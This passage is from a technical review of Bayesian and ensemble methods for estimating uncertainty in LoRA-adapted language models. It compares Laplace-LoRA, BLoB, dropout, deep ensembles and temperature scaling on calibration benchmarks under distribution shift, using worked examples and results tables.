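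EWC is harder to apply to a foundation model because the Fisher information has to come from the earlier data, which people who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have. The penalty could also work against an ensemble that shares one backbone, because it pulls every member towards the same θ*. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that other strong pulls towards the pre-trained model could eliminate the gain from a LoRA ensemble. In the experiments by Susmelj and colleagues, each ensemble member had its own θ*, and the members of Dropsembles were missing different weights.

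### Gaussian distributions over adapter weights

Unlike dropout, a Gaussian distribution over the adapter's weights can leave a weight near zero uncertain.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, start from a finished LoRA adapter and leave its weights unchanged. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, places a Gaussian around the fitted values θ̂ of A and B:

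θ ~ N(θ̂, (F + λI)⁻¹)

F is the Fisher information matrix for the tuning data and λ is the precision of the prior (one over its variance). Where the data determine the weights, F is large and the distribution is narrow. Where they don't, the variance returns to the prior's 1/λ. To make predictions, the method treats the network as linear around θ̂, which gives a model output the variance

g(x)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g(x)

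where g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the adapter's weights. An input whose gradient lies along directions that fine-tuning hardly explored therefore gets a large variance, as one would want under distribution shift.

For an adapter with 6 million weights, F would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues approximate it separately for each layer as a product of two matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other its gradients. They compress the larger matrix to a low rank. They choose λ by how well the resulting model explains the training data, so the method needs no held-out set.

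Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object that a method applied after training is limited by the weights that training happened to find. BLoB learns the means and the variances together during fine-tuning. It puts a distribution on A but not on B, so the adapted weights in one pass are

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ E)

M holds the means of A's entries, Ω holds their standard deviations, and E holds fresh standard normal noise. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. B has no noise, because noise there would disturb the pre-trained function from the first step. Leaving it out also roughly halves the extra memory. The training loss includes a KL penalty that pulls the distribution of each entry of A towards a prior with mean zero and standard deviation σₚ. If an entry has no effect on the rest of the loss, its mean goes to zero and its standard deviation to σₚ.

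BLoB treats the entries of A as independent, which loses some of the information in the data. Suppose an adapter has rank 1, two inputs and one output, with B fixed at 1. All the tuning inputs are (1, 1), so the data determine the sum of the two weights in A but not their difference. With a prior precision of 1 and data that add 100 to the precision of each weight, the standard deviations of the output are:

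| Input | Exact Gaussian | Best Gaussian with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The exact distribution makes the unfamiliar input 14 times as uncertain as the familiar one, but the independent distribution makes them equally uncertain. Laplace-LoRA can keep at least part of this difference because its approximation records how a layer's inputs vary together.

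Training-free Bayesianization also starts from a finished adapter. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, describe it as a search over low-rank isotropic Gaussians, which have the same spread in every direction of a small subspace. If U is a set of r perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of B, an update of this kind has the form

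W = W₀ + BA + σUE

and the search only has to choose σ. The total variance of the layer's output is then σ²r‖x‖². In a layer whose inputs all have the same length, every input receives the same amount of noise, so any difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has to arise from how the rest of the network responds to that noise.

### Learned masks and input-dependent noise

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DALorRA, keeps the random masks of dropout but learns how often to apply them:

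W = W₀ + BDA

D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that switches each rank component on or off, and πⱼ is the learned probability that component j is on. These probabilities add only 520 parameters to a rank-8 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. Training uses continuous values in place of the zeros and ones, as in Concrete Dropout.

To test whether learning the probabilities matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained adapters while randomly removing a fixed number of the eight components at each step. Even with the best fixed number, these adapters did worse than those with learned masks. Removing many components severely reduced accuracy on two tasks and slightly improved it on a third, so no single dropout rate suited every task.

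Learning πⱼ doesn't change what the noise multiplies, however. The variance of one layer's output is

Σ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)(aⱼ·x)²‖bⱼ‖²

which is still zero when Ax is zero. If a component has no effect on the loss, its πⱼ returns to the prior, but the resulting noise acts on a component that contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty at the level of rank components may miss uncertainty about individual weights, and they suggest combining the two.

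*BaLoRA* lets the size of the noise depend on the input. A small extra network computes a factor α(x), and each entry of A receives Gaussian noise with a variance of α(x) times the entry's square. In one pass, the layer's output is

W₀x + BAx + B(√d(x) ∘ ε), with dᵢ(x) = α(x) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²xⱼ²

where ε holds r standard normal numbers. The paper claims that inputs in the null space of A carry no uncertainty, but its own formula contradicts this. For A = (1, −1) and x = (1, 1), Ax is zero but d(x) is 2α(x).

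The input-dependent factor α(x) is trained only on the tuning data. It could in principle rise on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the loss requires this. Its value there is an extrapolation by another network fine-tuned on the same examples.

*BaLoRA* compares its method with ensembles at predicting the band gap (an electronic property) of porous crystals. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.346 for *BaLoRA*, 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters and 0.259 for an ensemble of a LoRA variant called DoRA. *BaLoRA* used a single fine-tuning run. Its correlation is still only moderate, about as high as the best that Gleave and Irving found for reward models. The test crystals also come from the same dataset as the tuning data.

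All five adapter methods leave W₀ fixed, so none of them gives the backbone any variance. They differ in what they make random:

| Method | What is random | Variance of one layer when the average adapter output is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | All entries of A and B | Usually above zero |
| BLoB | Entries of A | Usually above zero |
| Training-free Bayesianization | Noise of equal size within a small subspace | Above zero |
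| DALorRA | Rank components, on or off | Zero if Ax = 0 |
| *BaLoRA* | Entries of A, with noise scaled by the input | Usually above zero |

Kobayashi and colleagues' sub-networks and Dropsembles do vary the pre-trained weights, but they require a separate modified network for each member.

### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

All the methods so far infer unfamiliarity from a spread of predictions. An alternative is to measure directly how far an input lies from the tuning data in the backbone's features. If μ is the mean of the tuning examples' features and S is their covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

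D²(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the tuning data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.01. An input at (2, 0) has a distance of 1, but an input at (0, 1) has a distance of 10, although it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance. The calculation needs one pass through the backbone and no ensemble.

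The covariance matrix S is hard to estimate from little data. If the backbone has 4,096 features, a training set of 397 questions can vary in at most 396 directions, so S has no inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes S invertible, but the Mahalanobis distance in the other 3,700 directions then depends on that constant.

A linear head with a Gaussian posterior over its weights uses a similar calculation, since its variance is also largest in feature directions that the training examples rarely covered. *RewardUQ* found that the quality of such a head depends heavily on the backbone's features.

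A question's distance from the tuning data, measured on the backbone's frozen features, cannot reveal that the question is unfamiliar if the backbone gives it the same features as a familiar one. This measure can also raise false alarms, because a question can lie far from the tuning data even if the model learned to answer it in pre-training.

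## Which estimates hold up in tests under shift?

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared uncertainty methods on data that differed more and more from the training set, such as photographs with increasing blur or noise. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew, but deep ensembles did best on most measures. Dropout applied only before the last layer showed less uncertainty on shifted inputs than dropout throughout the network, as expected when every pass shares the same features. Temperature scaling worked under mild shift but did worse than the ensembles under severe shift.

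The image classifiers in that study were trained from scratch, so the members of each ensemble had different starting weights. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles lost their advantage when the members were fine-tuned copies of a language model. They measured DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group of test examples it handled worst. A single model scored 0.420, an ensemble 0.419 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.326. The ensemble's result suggests that its members mostly failed on the same examples.

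### Tuning on OpenBookQA and testing elsewhere

Most later tests of LoRA adapters follow a protocol that Yang and colleagues introduced with Laplace-LoRA. Researchers fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, then measure its accuracy, ECE and NLL on ARC, which also contains school science questions, and on MMLU subjects, which are further from the tuning data.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applied this protocol to Llama 2 7B with three seeds. The paper's own method learns a probability distribution over both adapter matrices. The table gives the NLL, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all four options would score 1.39.

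| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.71 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.14 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| BLoB | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
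| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

On all four MMLU subjects, the single adapter, dropout and the checkpoint ensemble scored worse than uniform guessing would have, although they were more accurate. On law, the single adapter had an accuracy of 37.4 per cent and an ECE of 35.2 per cent. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 73 per cent. Dropout did about the same, with an accuracy of 37.9 per cent and an ECE of 34.2 per cent.

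The checkpoint ensemble did better than dropout, but it is a poor substitute for a deep ensemble because its members come from one training run. When Lin and colleagues both tuned and tested on ARC, the ensemble's accuracy, ECE and NLL were almost identical to the single adapter's. They compare deep ensembles only on resource use, so the table does not show how well separately tuned copies would perform.

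ECE and NLL can also rank methods differently. On the health questions, BLoB had a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling (16.4 versus 17.4 per cent) but a higher NLL (1.94 versus 1.36), probably because it made more errors with extreme confidence.

Researchers disagree on how much ordinary ensembles of adapters help. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph reported clear gains from them. A year later, a different Wang and colleagues, who proposed BLoB, wrote that early attempts to combine adapters with dropout or ensembles had brought only marginal improvements. Settling this would require comparing both methods with separately tuned members, on several sizes of model.

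### Ten adapters and ten dropout passes

Samplawski and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles in their benchmark, Bayesian Adaptation Gym. They used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer and on the output layer. The deep ensemble had ten adapters trained with different seeds. The dropout model was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 inside its adapters and ran ten times on each test question. The researchers repeated each experiment with four seeds.

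For the older protocol, they tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU: biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. This table averages the NLL over the five subjects:

| Parameters | Single adapter | Dropout, 10 passes | Ensemble, 10 adapters | Temperature scaling | BLoB, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
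| 1.7 billion | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 4 billion | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 8 billion | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

These numbers are not comparable with those for Llama 2, because the backbones, test questions and adapter placement all differ. Lin and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, while Samplawski and colleagues trained for a fixed 5,000 steps. The ranking of methods within each table is more informative, and dropout scores close to the single adapter in both.

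The ensemble had a lower NLL than the single adapter in 24 of the 25 combinations of model size and subject. The 2019 ranking therefore holds in part, since an ensemble still beats one model and usually beats dropout. But temperature scaling, which uses only one adapter and one pass, beat the ensemble in 23 of the 25 combinations.

Every method was less well calibrated under shift. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.056 on OpenBookQA to an average of 0.218 on MMLU with a single adapter, from 0.057 to 0.192 with the ensemble, and from 0.033 to 0.126 with temperature scaling. All three had an accuracy between 0.67 and 0.69 on MMLU, so the differences in calibration there came almost entirely from their confidence.

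Dropout had a small effect on Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), as it did on Qwen3. On SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, it lowered Gemma 3's NLL from 0.74 to 0.68, while BLoB lowered it to 0.29. Samplawski and colleagues also varied the adapters' rank and found the same broad pattern at every rank they tried.

### Why one number does so well

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by the same number T. For a yes/no question, a logit of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.982. With T = 2, the logit becomes 2 and the probability 0.881. If a model always gives its chosen answer a logit of 4 and is right on 80 per cent of questions, this scaling lowers its NLL from 0.82 to 0.53, because it reduces the loss on wrong answers by more than it raises the loss on correct ones.

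The experimenter chooses T by minimising the NLL on labelled validation questions from the tuning task. If the tuned model is overconfident on these questions, T is above 1 and softens every prediction, including those on MMLU. The method therefore helps under shift when the model is overconfident in the same way on both sets of questions.

Much of the overconfidence in these tests probably comes from repeated training on the same examples. With a batch size of 4, 5,000 steps cover 20,000 examples. The effect shows on Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model has to choose the right person or thing to fill a blank. Samplawski and colleagues trained on four sizes of this dataset. The table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary test questions, with no shift:

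| Training questions | Approximate passes through them | Single adapter | Dropout | Ensemble | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.54 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 640 | 31 | 2.61 | 2.37 | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

They conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data are scarce, because the methods' results converge as the dataset grows. But the number of passes over the data also falls as the dataset grows. A single adapter trained 125 times on the same 160 questions is easy to beat, and stopping training earlier might have removed much of the difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of having little data from the effect of training on it for too long.

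The comparison also favours temperature scaling, which needs labelled validation data that the other methods don't. For Winogrande, the benchmark's validation set has 30,164 questions, almost 190 times as many as the smallest training set. Fitting the temperature takes far fewer questions, but someone with thousands of spare labels would normally train on them.

Temperature scaling is also weaker on some text-generation tasks. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems step by step. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL of its reasoning only from 2.17 to 1.96, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.81 and Bayesian-LoRA to 0.51. Dropout again stayed close to the ordinary model, at 2.10. This test did not involve a shift either.

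Samplawski and colleagues nevertheless make a good case against the OpenBookQA protocol. They argue that on tasks where fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy, Bayesian adaptation becomes a "very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process". If an elaborate posterior and a single fitted number perform about the same under a protocol, the results give little reason to use the posterior. Fine-tuning may improve accuracy on ARC-Challenge even less than the small gain in their summary suggests, because their detailed results list the tuned accuracy as 0.912, the same as before tuning.

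### The same logic in a different notation

Their replacement for the older protocol includes a task with much more to learn. The model is given a logic circuit drawn in text characters, with a value for each input, and has to work out whether the output is true or false. The same problem can be written as a logical formula, so fine-tuning on one form and testing on the other changes the notation but not the reasoning. This makes it a useful example of near shift.

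Models tuned on circuits often stayed accurate on formulas. The single adapter's accuracy fell from 0.841 to 0.831 at 0.6 billion parameters and from 0.842 to 0.823 at 8 billion. Samplawski and colleagues say that models generalise well in this direction, but they did so less well at the sizes in between, where accuracy fell to 0.784 at 1.7 billion parameters and to 0.660 at 4 billion, with large differences between seeds.

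Models tuned on formulas did much worse on circuits. At 4 billion parameters, the single adapter, dropout and Laplace-LoRA all had an accuracy of 0.613, with no variation between seeds to three decimal places. These models probably gave the same answer to every circuit, and that answer was correct for 61.3 per cent of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy before tuning supports this, since it was 0.387, exactly what the opposite answer would score.

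Fine-tuning on circuits taught the model less than the rise in accuracy from 0.387 to 0.842 suggests, because a model that always gave the more common answer would score 0.613.

Here are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, tuned on formulas and tested on circuits:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.645 | 0.108 | 0.624 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.669 | 0.109 | 0.614 |
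| Ensemble, 10 adapters | 0.652 | 0.098 | 0.585 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.645 | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| BLoB | 0.740 | 0.145 | 0.583 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 0.589 | 0.036 | 0.668 |

Training-free Bayesianization had by far the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy, so choosing a method by ECE alone would select the one that transferred least. If 61.3 per cent of the circuits share an answer, a model that ignored the circuit and always gave that answer a probability of 0.613 would have an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.667, almost the same as Training-free Bayesianization's NLL of 0.668. BLoB had the highest accuracy and the lowest NLL, despite having the highest ECE in the table.

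Temperature scaling did not help here because the model was already well calibrated on the validation data. After tuning on formulas, its ECE on new formulas was about 0.02 at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. At 4 billion, temperature scaling made predictions on circuits worse, raising NLL from 0.773 to 0.848 and ECE from 0.266 to 0.293. The fitted temperature was presumably a little below 1, which would have sharpened predictions that were already too confident. The ensemble had an NLL of 0.705 and dropout 0.750. All three methods did worse than giving both answers a probability of 0.5, which yields an NLL of 0.693.

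This is closer to what Ovadia and colleagues found. One fitted number can correct overconfidence visible in validation data, but the fit does not account for overconfidence that appears only after a shift. On this evidence, averaging ten adapters gives modest protection against the second kind.

### Noise in medical images

For a test on radiology images, Samplawski and colleagues used SLAKE's English yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains a liver. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images, then added increasing noise to the test images to imitate faults in image acquisition, which matter in medical use. They evaluated each of the four trained models ten times because the noise is random.

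Accuracy fell sharply for every method as the noise grew. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA tuning had low average predictive entropy on the questions it got wrong, so the model was still confident in its errors on badly damaged images. Entropy on wrong answers was much higher for BLoB, Laplace-LoRA, training-free Bayesianization and ScalaBL, which comes from some of the same researchers and learns a distribution over one number for each rank component. Temperature scaling was competitive with these four methods.

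Even before the researchers added noise to the images, dropout had a worse NLL (1.06) than a single adapter (0.98), the ensemble (0.72) or temperature scaling (0.27).

High entropy on wrong answers is desirable, but it is not enough to show that a method detects damaged images, because a method that is less certain about everything would also produce it. For yes/no questions, temperature scaling does only this. Entropy depends only on the size of the logit, so dividing every logit by the same T leaves the images ranked in the same order by entropy. The AUROC for separating noisy images from clean ones, or wrong answers from right ones, is therefore the same as for the original adapter.

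Suppose the single adapter has logits of 6 on a clean image and 5 on a noisy one, which give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.993. With T = 5, the logits become 1.2 and 1.0, and the probabilities fall to 0.77 and 0.73. The confidence on the noisy image now looks suitably low, but it is almost as low on the clean one. A person who can check only half of the images would choose the same half with or without temperature scaling.

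With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how some questions rank by entropy, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. It still uses only one model's logits, so it adds no evidence about what another copy would have predicted.

### Using disagreement to choose training data

The benchmark's active-learning experiment does use disagreement directly, to select which examples a person should label next. Samplawski and colleagues used their own task, SymbolicRegressionQA, in which the model sees a plotted curve and chooses which of four formulas produced it. A generator can supply almost unlimited new questions, which the researchers consider unlikely to overlap with typical pre-training data.

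Each run started with ten random labelled questions. The researchers tuned a new adapter on them for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 questions from the unlabelled pool, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. They then repeated the process with the larger set. They scored questions by mutual information for methods that produce several predictions, and by predictive entropy for single adapters, with or without temperature scaling.

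All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower NLL than the single adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, and deep ensembles and training-free Bayesianization were also strong. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA was the exception because the Fisher information was poorly estimated from so few examples. BLoB performed about as well as dropout, although it had been clearly better in the ordinary calibration tests. Calibration rankings therefore did not predict which method would be most useful for choosing data.

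This is the benchmark's best evidence for using several predictions, but the methods differ both in which questions they choose and in how they make predictions after training. An ensemble could achieve a lower NLL by averaging even if its choice of questions were no better than random. Training the same kind of model on the questions each method selected would test the choice alone. Gleave and Irving's comparison with random selection came closer to this test and showed no significant gain.

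### The cost of several predictions

In the benchmark, dropout, ensembles and most of the Bayesian methods were much slower than a single adapter because they need several passes per question, and none was significantly faster than the others. The passes ran one after another, so peak memory was nearly the same as for one adapter. Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes but needed far more memory than any other method, and the difference grew with backbone size.

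Deep ensembles take longer to train than dropout because each member needs its own run. A typical benchmark run took 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so ten runs in sequence would take between 50 minutes and more than three hours. That is manageable for a small adapter, and the repeated passes at inference may matter more. Lin and colleagues estimate that inference takes about three times as much compute with a three-member deep ensemble as with a single adapter, and about four times as much with four dropout passes. Dropout barely changed the predictions in either study, so its extra passes had very little benefit.

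Samplawski and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They recommend BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free Bayesianization as the most promising Bayesian methods, and report that these often outperform deep ensembles with less training time. The advice about temperature scaling is sound when the validation data resemble the data in use, but it can fail when they don't, as with the logic circuits.

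### What the average prediction conceals

The tables in both studies report accuracy, ECE and NLL, and the benchmark adds the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. These metrics evaluate the averaged prediction, not whether mutual information is higher on unfamiliar questions or on questions the model gets wrong. A method can therefore have a good NLL without any disagreement between predictions. Temperature scaling makes only one prediction per input, yet it had the best NLL in most of the MMLU tests.

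NLL does contain some indirect information about disagreement. If M members give the right answer probabilities p₁ to p_M, averaging them lowers the NLL on that question, relative to the members' own average, by

ln(p̄) − (1/M) Σ ln(pₘ)

This gain is zero when the members agree and positive otherwise. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the right answer, their average NLL is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69, a gain of 0.51. If both assign it 0.1, the average and ensemble NLLs are both 2.30, so the gain is zero.

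If the copies disagree more about unfamiliar subjects, the gain should therefore be larger on MMLU than on OpenBookQA. It was larger at all five model sizes, with the single adapters standing in for the ensemble members. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference in NLL between one adapter and ten was 0.07 on OpenBookQA and 0.16 on MMLU. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 0.15 and 0.58. This suggests that the copies don't converge on the same confident answers, which would be encouraging.

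But the single adapters may not be representative of the ensemble's members. Because the gain can't be negative, an ensemble's NLL can't exceed its members' average NLL. On SymbolicRegressionQA, trained on the full dataset, the 8-billion-parameter ensemble had an NLL of 0.132 and the single adapter had 0.092. The ensemble's members must therefore have been worse, on average, than the single adapter. The same was true on the logic circuits at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The benchmark trains the ten adapters in parallel, which may have made each one's training less effective.

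Adapters with less training tend to be less confident, which can lower NLL under shift even if the ensemble's members don't disagree in useful ways. The 14-billion-parameter ensemble's strong NLL result may therefore come partly from weaker members and only partly from the differences between them. The ensemble was less accurate than the single adapter on all five MMLU subjects, which would be unexpected if its ten members were each as good as that adapter.

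The few earlier experiments that measured detection had much less favourable results. The LoRA ensembles of Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, and those of Balabanov and Linander, sometimes did no better than chance, apparently because the models' training had already covered the supposedly unfamiliar subjects.

The circuit task would allow a fairer test. A model tuned on formulas has not learned to handle circuits, so its uncertainty should be higher on them. An experimenter could mix formulas and circuits, rank them by mutual information from ten adapters and, separately, from ten dropout passes, and compute each ranking's AUROC twice, first with circuits as the positive cases and then with wrong answers. The entropy of a single adapter would be the baseline. Temperature scaling could not improve that baseline's AUROC on these true-or-false questions, so any advantage of the ensemble would have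 to come from its additional predictions.
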